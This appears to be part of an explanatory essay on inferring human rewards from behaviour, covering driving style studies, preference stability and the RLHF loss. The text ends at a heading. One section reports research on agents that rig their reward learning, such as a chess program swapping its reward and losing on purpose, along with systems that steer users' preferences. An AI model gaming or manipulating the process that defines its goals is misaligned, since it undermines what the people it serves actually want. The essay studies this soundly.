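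A wrong reward can even predict behaviour perfectly. Suppose an observer watches the hyperbolic discounter walk up the road and stop at the snack stand every day. Someone who preferred snacks to meals would do the same, because the stand is on the way to the restaurant. Testing on more days with the stand open would never distinguish the two explanations, because their predictions differ only when something changes. If the stand closed, the person who preferred snacks would stay at home, while the hyperbolic discounter would carry on to the restaurant.

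In other cases the right reward predicts behaviour slightly better, but not by enough for an algorithm to find it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model with the correct goal could be right every time, but two small mistakes about how the person pursues it would reduce its accuracy to 98%, below that of the wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that real behaviour contains more clues, since someone who studies for an exam does it differently from someone who reads for fun. But they point to language modelling, where simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models that took account of grammatical structure.

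*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports results for simulated people who were extremely short-sighted ($\gamma = 0.1$). A Boltzmann model with a fitted $\beta$ matched their behaviour almost exactly. But a robot using this model did worse than one whose model included the short-sightedness, because nearly every candidate reward matched the behaviour equally well.

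The held-out episodes used new road layouts and traffic but the same task, so copying people's actions was enough to do well. A stronger test would change the situation so that rival rewards predict different choices, as closing the snack stand does. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward. For the person with the boring task, that would mean giving the prediction for day 100 much more weight than those for the 99 days before it. But the observer already needs some idea of what the person is working towards to know which day matters.

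## When should a departure from the model count as a preference?

Designers of self-driving cars have often assumed that a car should drive like its owner. If so, IRL could learn the right style from the owner's driving. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* In a simulator, 15 students drove a 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or stopping at a traffic light. In a second session, they repeated some of these tasks as passengers in four automated cars. One car replayed the participant's own driving and one replayed another participant's. The researchers had prepared the driving styles of the other two, one aggressive and one defensive.

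Participants didn't know that one of the cars was copying their own driving, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to disguise it. After each task, participants rated how much they would like each car for everyday use and how closely it matched their own driving. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score, which averaged measures such as following distance, braking distance and speed in turns.

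On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, and 9 of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. Yet on each task, 80–93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, though 46–67% were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the preferred style correlated at 0.86 with that of the style people believed was theirs, but the believed and actual styles correlated at only 0.40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

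The study was small, the simulator didn't reproduce the feel of motion, and participants could choose from only four styles. Random guesses would have been wrong 75% of the time, so people had some idea of their own style, though not a reliable one. The gap also varied by task. It was statistically significant on two of the four, and on one of the others people leaned towards a less defensive style than their own. One participant, riding in a copy of their own driving, said "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". So a fixed correction, such as driving a little more cautiously than the owner, would not work.

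A car built from an accurate model of how these people drove would not have suited some of them. So a designer has to decide which parts of a person's behaviour the car should copy.

### One late stop, three cars

Braking distance is a good test case. Suppose a driver approaches a red light at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and starts to brake 30 m before the line. The observer assumes that she weighs time against comfort. Each second costs her $w$, and each m/s² of braking costs her 1. If she brakes steadily from distance $d$ at speed $v$, she reaches the line $d/v$ seconds later than if she had not braked, and she slows at a rate of $v^2/2d$. The stop therefore costs her

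$$w\,\frac{d}{v} + \frac{v^2}{2d}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when} \qquad w = \frac{v^3}{2d^2}.$$

With $d = 30$, $w$ is 1.88. That is the right answer if she has a taste for speed and chose the distance deliberately. But she may overestimate distances by half, and have believed that she was braking from 45 m. She then wanted a gentler stop, and $w$ is only 0.83. Or she may brake at 30 m out of habit, having learned it years ago in another car and never considered an alternative. In that case her braking says nothing about $w$, and the designer has to get a value from somewhere else, such as a default of 0.5. A car that optimises her reward then behaves as follows:

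| Why she brakes late | Value of $w$ | Car starts braking at 15 m/s | Car starts braking at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for speed | 1.88 | 30 m | 65 m |
| Misjudged distance | 0.83 | 45 m | 97 m |
| Habit | 0.5 (default) | 58 m | 125 m |

Her behaviour fits all three explanations, so choosing among them depends partly on what the designer thinks the car should aim for. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several possible aims for AI systems, including revealed preferences, informed preferences and values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) places maximum-entropy IRL under revealed preferences. It suggests that methods which try to remove cognitive biases, like the program that inferred a preference for the vegetarian café, aim to recover informed preferences.

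### Deferring to what people do

On the revealed-preference view, the car should do what the driver's choices show she prefers. This view comes from economics, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preference data in training language models to the same theory.

The best argument for counting a departure as a preference is that the driver usually knows more than the observer does. She knows how wet the road is, how close the next car is and how late she is running. An observer who calls her braking a mistake may not know her reason for it, as with the commuter's early meetings. Letting designers decide which choices are errors is also dangerous, because they can then replace her tastes with their own and describe the result as what she really wants.

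*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) objects that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, meaning that they have adjusted to whatever was available. Late braking could reflect any of these. If it is a habit, the driver may have no settled preference about it. If she misjudges distances, she is misinformed. If she brakes late because she likes speed, her preference may endanger the driver behind. If she has only driven a car with very sharp brakes, she may have come to like sudden stops because she never experienced anything else.

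A defender of the view can answer the second case by including the driver's beliefs in the model. She chose what she believed was a 45 m stop, so her choice revealed a preference for that. This is a good reply, but the observer would need to know what she believed, which her braking doesn't show.

The simulator study raises a different difficulty, because participants' ratings as passengers conflicted with their driving. Both are choices, so deferring to people's choices doesn't settle which ones to follow. The conflict need not mean that anyone made a mistake. A driver knows when the braking will start and a passenger doesn't, so the same person could like late braking when driving and early braking as a passenger. The sensible response is to give more weight to choices about what the machine will actually do, which for an automated car means choices made as a passenger. But the difference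 between driving and riding doesn't explain why so many participants failed to recognise their own driving.

### What an informed driver would choose

On the informed-preference view, the driver's preferences are what she would want if she were rational and had the facts. This fits how people treat their own mistakes. If she learned she had been braking from 30 m when she meant to brake from 45 m, she would probably not want a car that reproduced the error.

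The main objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as an error. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) notes that researchers would have to apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe. That filter can't come from the behaviour itself, so a designer who dislikes fast driving could attribute every late stop to misjudgement.

When the problem is missing information, though, the designer can put the true distance on the dashboard and watch what the driver does instead of guessing. If she starts braking from 45 m, she has made the correction herself. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) helps to explain how her choice could change while her values stay the same. Preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options, whereas the paper defines values as the criteria a person uses to choose, excluding any that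 are only a means to something else. The driver's criterion might be to get home quickly without frightening the children. The braking distance she thinks best then depends on the facts she has, and can change when she gets better information.

This works less well for the requirement that she be rational. Suppose she brakes late only when she is in a hurry, and regrets it when she is calm. She is no better informed about distances when calm, so we need a further argument to call her calm judgement the more rational one. If late braking is purely a habit, there may be no fact about what she would prefer until she has tried something else.

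*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, treats informed preferences as only a partial solution. Relying on them works when a person's preferences change because the person has learned or thought about something, but it gives a machine no guidance when preferences change without becoming better informed.

### A standard for the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that a system serving one person in a particular role should meet the normative standards of that role. For a general-purpose assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't assume they know for certain what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, puts the person's values ahead of a momentary request, and refuses to harm others.

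Part of their argument is that developers already do something like this. People who compare a language model's answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would enjoy. Their judgments are evidence about a standard, though developers call them preferences.

The late stop shows why a standard might be necessary. If the driver likes speed and the car brakes from 45 m, her reward is 0.63 lower than for the stop she wanted. If she misjudged the distance and the car copies her 30 m, her reward is 0.42 lower than it should be. Her own reward therefore gives no special reason for caution. The reason is the safety of the driver behind, which her reward doesn't include. A standard for carrying passengers could include it, for example by forbidding braking harder than 3 m/s² except in an emergency. At 15 m/s, the car would then have to start braking at least 37.5 m from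 the line.

The driver with a taste for speed would get 37.5 m under this rule instead of 30 m, while the other two cars would not change. So the standard limits how much her preference can matter, but the car still has to learn it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, and say this is a separate task from learning how to help in light of them. They also consider reward learning appropriate for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as time against comfort when planning a trip.

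*Positive Alignment* (2026) also holds that role-appropriate standards may sometimes override preferences, which raises the question of who sets those standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on them. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that if the people negotiating have bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. For example, if everyone in a town drives too close to the car in front, the agreed standard might allow it. The paper instead proposes starting with minimum standards that are not open to negotiation, and admits that this would exclude many preferences people have.

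Someone has to choose the floor as well, so this doesn't remove the disagreement. But a written standard such as "no braking above 3 m/s²" has the practical advantage that people can read it and argue about it. If a designer instead builds the same caution into the human model by assuming that late brakers misjudge distances, the designer's choice looks like a discovery about the driver.

### Evidence from outside the driving

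A designer can often learn more about why someone brakes late by giving them information, letting them try alternatives or asking them. The three explanations make different predictions:

| What the designer does | Taste for speed | Misjudged distance | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays the true distance as she drives | She still brakes at 30 m | She moves to about 45 m | She still brakes at 30 m, at least at first |
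| Lets her try cars that brake at 30, 45 and 58 m, unlabelled | She prefers 30 m | She prefers 45 m | She could prefer any of them |
| Asks after a hard stop whether she wishes she had braked earlier | No | Yes | She may not have thought about it |

The distance display identifies a misjudgement, but it doesn't show whether a driver brakes late from taste or from habit. The unlabelled rides help, since a driver who brakes late out of habit may well prefer a gentler car once she has tried one. If she still chooses the 30 m car, the designer has good reason to respect her choice, within whatever limits protect other people. The rides aren't conclusive, though, because a driver with a taste for speed might still prefer gentle braking when someone else is in control.

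People's stated preferences are weaker evidence when they are about a description rather than an experience. Most participants in the simulator study preferred the car they believed drove like them, so many would presumably have agreed in advance that a car should copy their driving. But such a car might have disappointed those who didn't recognise their own style. A designer therefore learns more by asking "do you want this car?" after a ride than by asking "do you want a car that drives like you?"

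Regret is useful because it comes after the person has seen the result, but whether they report it depends on when they are asked. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person still supports a course of events, judged by their preferences at some later time $T$. Endorsement is low if the person would by then prefer a readily available alternative. The driver might regret a hard stop just after making it but be glad of it ten minutes later, when she catches her train. The paper fixes a single $T$ for simplicity and mentions judging over a longer period, or discounting later regret, as alternatives. A designer would also have to decide how to measure endorsement and which parts of the journey to treat as open to change.

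Luck can distort regret too. If the light turns green just after she brakes early, she may wish she had waited, even though braking early was the right decision given what she knew.

### Showing people the inferred reward

A more direct approach is to show the person what the system has inferred and let them correct it. They could, for example, watch the machine act on its current reward. In the coffee-carrying study by Merker and colleagues, participants who watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the feature it was uncertain about, although some found that seeing the path made its flaws easier to spot. A passenger who watches a car brake late may likewise be unable to tell whether it has learned that she likes speed or that she doesn't mind hard stops. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could name the features it is unsure about and ask whether they matter before it requests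 more demonstrations. This would directly address whether the person doesn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that states its guess in words. In their first study, 21 people taught it what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a simple simulated world, where a character collects apples among orchards that belong to different characters. The procedure went like this:

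1. The person looked at a few examples and explained why each was or wasn't respectful.
2. A language model (GPT-3.5) stated which criteria it thought the person was using, and suggested others they might consider.
3. The person said which of these mattered and why. If their definition had changed, they could go through the examples again.
4. The system then asked about the example it was least certain of.

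The language model then used the whole conversation to judge new examples, so the inferred reward was a yes-or-no judgement rather than a set of weights. A second study, with nine participants, used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

To test the system, the researchers had each person label 50 scenarios. They compared it with a version that saw the person's explanations of examples but didn't discuss its guesses with them, and with a small neural network trained on 30 of that person's labels:

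| How the system learned | Accuracy on respect | Accuracy on driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Explanations and discussion of its guesses | 68% | 65% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels | 59% | 79% |

The figures for respect weight both answers equally, so guessing would score 50%. Discussing the guesses helped in both studies, though the evidence from the second is weaker (nine people, p = 0.05). The conversational system needed only four examples for respect and six for the dilemmas. But in the dilemmas, collecting more labels worked better than discussion. One participant described deciding some difficult cases on "vibes", and people can't easily correct a stated criterion they never consciously used.

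Seven of the 21 participants in the first study changed their definition enough to go through the examples again, as did one of the nine in the second study. In interviews, several people said the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit, because people often work out their preferences in a new situation by thinking about them.

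It also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, because people labelled the test scenarios after the conversation. If a person adopted a criterion the system suggested and then labelled scenarios by it, the system's accuracy would rise even if the suggestion had been arbitrary. Researchers could check for this by collecting some labels before the conversation and more a few weeks later, or by giving some participants randomly chosen suggestions.

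The late braker could be influenced in the same way. If the car tells her that she seems to enjoy fast driving, she may agree, even if she only misjudged the distance. It would be safer to show her where she brakes and ask for her own explanation before offering one.

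## What if the person is still learning, or the system changes them?

When the late braker agrees that she enjoys fast driving, the car may have helped her notice something about herself, or it may have given her the idea. Either way, she doesn't fit the assumption in most reward inference that people's preferences, and their knowledge of them, stay fixed. In an assistance game, for instance, the person knows their own reward from the start. But people often find out what they like by trying things, and they sometimes answer the same question differently on different days.

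### Helping someone who doesn't yet know what they like

Suppose someone has just moved to the commuter's town. Everyone knows that the fast road gives a pleasant trip on half of all mornings. The river road gives one on 70% of mornings, but the newcomer can only discover this by driving it. They try the river road first, and from then on ask for whichever road has the better average so far. If the first trip is bad, they always ask for the fast road afterwards and never learn that the river road is better. An observer who assumes that people know their own reward will become more and more confident that this person dislikes the river. About 43% of such newcomers end up on the fast road for good, 30% after the first trip and another 13% after a later run of bad ones.

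Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this kind of problem. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. Regret is measured here against someone who played the best arm throughout. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an arm, based on what the earlier arms paid.
2. The robot sees the request and plays that arm or a different one.
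3. The person sees which arm the robot played and what it paid. The robot never sees the payout.

If the person already knows the arms and asks for the best one most often, the robot can play the most requested arm, and its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If the person is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. After the newcomer's bad first trip, an app that follows the most frequent request (and the latest one in a tie) drives the fast road every day. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and a robot can get stuck like this.

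Their remedy is for the robot to keep playing every arm, at longer and longer intervals. The app might insist on the river road on mornings 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, just nine trips in the first thousand mornings. The newcomer's average for the river road eventually approaches 70%, they start asking for it, and the app settles on it. The proof requires only that the person asks most often for the arm with the best average so far. The app succeeds because it gives the newcomer experiences they would not have sought, which it could not do by only observing them.

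Someone who learns badly alone can be easier to help. Suppose a different newcomer asks for the same road after a pleasant trip and the other road after an unpleasant one. Alone, they would drive the fast road on 37.5% of mornings forever. But the app can infer from each request whether the last trip was pleasant, so it can choose roads as well as the best possible learner could. More generally, Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can't do well unless the requests carry enough information. With four arms, a robot that picks the wrong arm at most 5% of the time must have received at least 0.9 bits of information about which arm is best.

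They also trained robots to assist simulated people over 50 rounds with four arms, where each success paid 1. The table shows how much the robot changed the total payout:

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of their learning | Robot assumes they already know the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same arm after a success, another after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
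| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Arms that could turn out to be good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal planning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The near-optimal planner had little to gain, and the researchers attribute the small loss in the middle column to their approximate training method. In four of the five rows, a robot that ignored the learning did more harm than good. A robot with the wrong model of the learning could also do harm. One trained for the person in the second row left the person in the first row 0.60 worse off. These people were all programs, so a designer would have to find out which strategy, if any, resembles a real newcomer's.

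### Watching a learner without helping

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an observer who can only watch. A learner acts and sees rewards, while a predictor sees only the actions and guesses the reward function at every step. The main assumption is that the learner's average regret vanishes over time. If $R^*$ is the true reward, $a^*$ the best action and $a_t$ the learner's action at step $t$, this means that

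$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t)\big) \le f(T),$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$.

The first way to score the predictor is by best-response error. At each step, someone takes the action that looks best under the predicted reward, and the error is the total true reward they lose. A very simple predictor does well on this score. It assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the learner did last and 0 to everything else, so anyone acting on the prediction repeats the learner's last action. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess, made before the learner has acted, costs at most 1. After that, the predictor repeats each of the learner's mistakes one step later, so

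$$\text{best-response error} \;\le\; 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t)\big) \;\le\; 1 + f(T).$$

If $f(T) = \sqrt{T}$, the error is at most 11 after 100 mornings and 101 after 10,000, or about 0.01 a morning. With several states, the predictor copies the learner's last action in each one, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues bound the error by $|S| + f(T)$, where $|S|$ is the number of states.

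The guarantee depends on how well the person learns. A newcomer who gave up on the river after one bad trip loses 0.2 every morning, so their average regret never vanishes, and copying them repeats their mistake. Even a good learner reveals little more than which action is best. If a learner takes the river road every morning, their regret is zero whether the river road is worth 1 and the fast road 0, or both are worth 0.5. No prediction can be close to both rewards, so in one of the two cases the predictor's total error grows in proportion to the number of mornings. More data doesn't help, because the learner never shows how much they would mind taking the other road.

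A learner who keeps making mistakes reveals more about the reward. In the second model, the learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule using their current estimate of the reward, which approaches the truth quickly enough that the average error goes to zero. The predictor counts how often the learner has taken each action and finds the reward that would produce those frequencies. Suppose a newcomer chooses between the roads with equal probability for 20 mornings, then learns that the river road is better by 0.85 and takes it 70% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the expected frequency after 100 mornings is 66%, from which the predictor estimates an advantage of 0.66. After 1,000 mornings, the frequency is 69.6% and the estimate is 0.83. The first 20 mornings lower the estimate, but their effect shrinks as the number of mornings grows.

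Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in general, provided that the predictor knows $\beta$ and fixes the constant that behaviour can't reveal. The bound gets worse if the learner rarely takes some action, because the predictor then has little evidence about it. Some of the other cases remain open:

| What the predictor has to get right | Learner whose average regret vanishes | Learner converging to Boltzmann rationality |
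|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| How a Boltzmann-rational person with the true reward would choose | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Proved possible only for the best action's identity, impossible for the values | Proved possible |

For a single repeated choice, the conjecture about the best action is less uncertain than it appears in the table. Choosing the action with the highest inferred reward loses at most twice the largest error in the inferred rewards, so the proved result in the bottom row already gives some guarantee. The conjectured bound would be stronger because it wouldn't depend on how often the learner takes their least favourite action.

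The Boltzmann model is also a strange description of learning, because the person eventually estimates every reward perfectly but still takes the worse road on 30% of mornings. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, and leave more realistic learners to future work.

### The same question twenty times

People also change their answers when they have received no new information. The walker who wanted a meal from a distance and a snack up close had moved between choices, but in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) kept the question the same. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like years of life gained and time on the waiting list. In the larger of the two studies,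 which analysed 52 participants, six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order.

Participants departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time for three easy pairs, and 12–14% of the time for three pairs that divided opinion. Someone who chose by tossing a coin twenty times would do so about 41% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

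Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. Reversals were more common when a participant's other choices suggested they gave the two patients similar priority.

That pattern could arise without anyone's reward changing. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ and a fixed advantage of 1.8 for one patient would choose the other patient 14% of the time, and would reverse more often if the advantage were smaller. Boerstler and colleagues also note that some participants may simply be indifferent between two patients. They add that the patients are not indifferent, so a system that allocates kidneys would still have to handle such cases deliberately.

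To look for changes in how people decided, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Models of a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed on 89%, so fitting error accounts for some of the disagreement. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the simulated person never wavered on close calls, and wavering would also make the models disagree. A simulated person with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise would be a fairer comparison.

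Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Average reversal rates ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair. The researchers divided participants at the median on two measures, how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and how well the models of their successive sessions agreed:

| Group | People | What happened over the sessions |
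|---|---|---|
| Steady answers, steady models | 147 | They relied more and more on the details that mattered most to them |
| Steady answers, changing models | 49 | The same, starting from more complicated models |
| Changing answers, steady models | 55 | They kept using many details, with little change |
| Changing answers, changing models | 153 | The weights they gave to different details shifted a lot |

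The evidence that the last group changed its mind is weaker than it seems. A person who answers erratically produces a different model in each session even if their weights are fixed. The measure of shifting weights also adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall. The stronger evidence is that a model trained on one session from this group usually became less accurate the further ahead it had to predict. A fixed reward with a constant amount of noise wouldn't cause that, though growing boredom might.

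The order of the answers can help to separate change from noise. Suppose two people choose between patients A and B twice in each of ten sessions. One tosses a coin every time, and the other chooses A throughout the first five sessions and B throughout the last five. Both choose A about half the time, but the coin-tosser's two answers within a session disagree about half the time, while the other person's never do. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views repeatedly to capture deeply held views instead of fleeting judgements. That works well for the coin-tosser, but averaging the second person's answers would wrongly suggest that they were indifferent between the patients throughout.

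Even when a person's choices clearly change, a system may not be right to follow the change. Keswani and colleagues note that people who came to rely on fewer details may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Working out what mattered would be a reason to give more weight to later answers, while tiredness would be a reason to give more weight to earlier ones. The choices are the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

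### When the system can choose the answer

A reward is harder to infer from a person who is still learning or behaves inconsistently. A different problem arises when the system pursues the reward while still inferring it, because it may score higher by steering the person's answers than by acting on them.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. The banking reward is easy to satisfy and gives 10 points, while the medical one gives 1. The child asks one parent, and the answer settles which reward counts. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents would say:

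| What the child knows about the answers | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be either | 50% | 50% | Can't be influenced |
| Each parent's answer is independent and equally likely to be either | 50% | 50% | Can't be rigged, but can be influenced |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Can be rigged |

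A process is unriggable if the agent's behaviour can't change the reward it should expect to learn. If $h$ is a complete record of what the agent did and saw, then

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, and must remain so from any later point in the process. In the third row it isn't, because the child picks the career by picking the parent.

Being uninfluenceable is a stricter condition. The correct reward must depend only on facts about the environment, $\mu$, which the agent can learn but not alter:

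$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

In the first row, asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled. In the second, the average is the same whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career. This can matter a great deal, as in Armstrong and colleagues' example of a chess program that is rewarded for either winning or losing, depending on a coin toss. Even if the program can swap the two outcomes beforehand, the chances stay at 50–50, so the process is unriggable. But the coin also decides which side the program plays, and without the swap the program is always rewarded for winning. Losing is much easier, so it makes the swap and loses on purpose.

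An agent that can rig the process may choose an action that lowers its score under every reward it is considering. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 9 points for banking are better than 1 for medicine. In a small simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the trained agent avoided asking either of them, so it stayed undecided between the two rewards and went for the banker's money. Its expected score, by its own measure, was 4.9 points, but under the correct reward it got −0.1, compared with 0.9 for going straight to the doctor's equipment.

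A navigation app could rig its learning without deceiving anyone. Suppose the commuter says they want the fast road when late and the scenic one when relaxed, and the fast road is easier for the app to get right. If the app learns from these answers and is also built to maximise the resulting score, it would gain by asking only on mornings when the commuter is late.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such process uninfluenceable by using a hypothetical answer. For example, the agent might have to pursue the reward that someone would have written down if nobody had switched the agent on. It could still forge a note, but the forgery would not be evidence of what the person would have written. But designers must define everything precisely in advance, including what counts as asking. A process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, yet designers often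 put a person in the loop so that the person can modify it.

Giving people what they would have asked for without the system also rules out useful influence. Without the app, 43% of the newcomers would have settled on the fast road. An app that followed this rule would keep them there, even though a few trips by the river would have changed their minds.

### Which version of the person should count?

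The newcomer's reward never changed, so the app could help them discover it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* considers people whose rewards do change. It adds a variable $\theta$ to the usual decision process for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they judge events. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's action affects both the next situation and the next $\theta$.

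In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates it at +100. If we score each step by Bob's rating at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert him. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period have a similar objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

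It seems obvious that the system should respect Bob's original view. But suppose the system offers piano lessons, which Bob hates at first and later loves, with the same numbers. Many people would now favour the later view. The mathematics is identical, so it can't determine which Bob should count. The paper compares eight possible standards, and each has a cost:

| What the system should satisfy | What can go wrong |
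|---|---|
| The person's judgement at each moment | Changing the person is worthwhile if the later gains are large enough |
| Their judgement at the end | Changing them is worthwhile even sooner, because earlier objections don't count |
| Their judgement at the start | It can lock in early views, or make the person's later self miserable |
| The judgements they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on that course, and may still influence them in unwanted ways |
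| Their current judgement, without altering how their judgements would have developed | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Their current judgement of the next step only | The system can't plan ahead, and may still influence them |
| One judgement that the designers consider correct | The designers must justify their choice, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Every judgement they could come to hold, each of which must rate the system at least as good as inaction | A single objection can rule out everything except inaction |

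The third standard protects Bob if he meets the system before he believes any conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the system keeps him believing them and steers him back if he starts to doubt. The standard can also fail someone whose early ambition would make them unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that follows his first wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

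Looking only one step ahead prevents the system from converting Bob, since the first step lowers the reward by 100. But it encourages clickbait, which attracts attention now and makes users distrust the recommendations later. A longer horizon would account for that distrust, but would also allow slower forms of influence. The last standard is the most cautious. It rules out the piano lessons as well as the conspiracy theories, because Bob's first self objects to both.

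Several of these standards require knowing how a person would have developed without the system. Researchers can estimate this for a group by withholding the system from some people, but for any one person they can only observe what happened. The 2025 study in which people taught a system what they meant by "respectful" lacked a comparison group that received no suggestions, so it can't show how many of the people who changed their definition would have done so anyway.

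## What happens when many people's judgements train one language model?

A chatbot serves many people at once, and its developers train it on the judgements of many people too. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. Annotators, who are often paid for the work, see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A neural network called the reward model learns to score the chosen responses above the rejected ones.
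3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

Developers can then ask annotators to compare the new model's responses and go through the steps again.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a Markov decision process with no given reward. The state is the text so far, and an action adds the next token (a word or a piece of one). The transitions are predictable because each token joins the end of the text. The reward has to come from data because nobody has a formula for how good the finished text is. The paper lists learning from comparisons separately from IRL in the narrow sense, which starts from demonstrations. But the inference works the same way if one treats a comparison as a choice between two options, as *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* does.

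### From Boltzmann rationality to a training loss

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. A Boltzmann-rational annotator picks the first with probability

$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\beta r_1}}{e^{\beta r_1} + e^{\beta r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Reward models normally set $\beta$ to 1, which leaves $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Taking the logarithm of that probability and reversing its sign gives the loss that the reward model minimises:

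$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

If the reward model scores response A 0.85 above response B, the loss is 0.36 when an annotator picks A and 1.20 when an annotator picks B. If annotators pick A seven times in ten, the average loss is lowest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, as in the commuter example.

The formula has no term for who answered. It assumes that all annotators share one reward and are equally reliable, on hard questions as well as easy ones. It also assumes that the order of the responses on the screen, the wording of the instructions and the annotator's mood make no difference. When one of these assumptions fails, the effect changes the inferred reward, because the formula has no separate term for it.

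The size of the reward matters in the third step. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point $\pi_0$. If the penalty is $\eta$ times the KL divergence between the two, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\eta}.$$

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. A's inferred advantage is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the original model gave A and B equally often and $\eta$ is 0.1, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time, so a narrow majority of annotators can determine what almost every user sees.

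### Do people judge the outcome or the decision?

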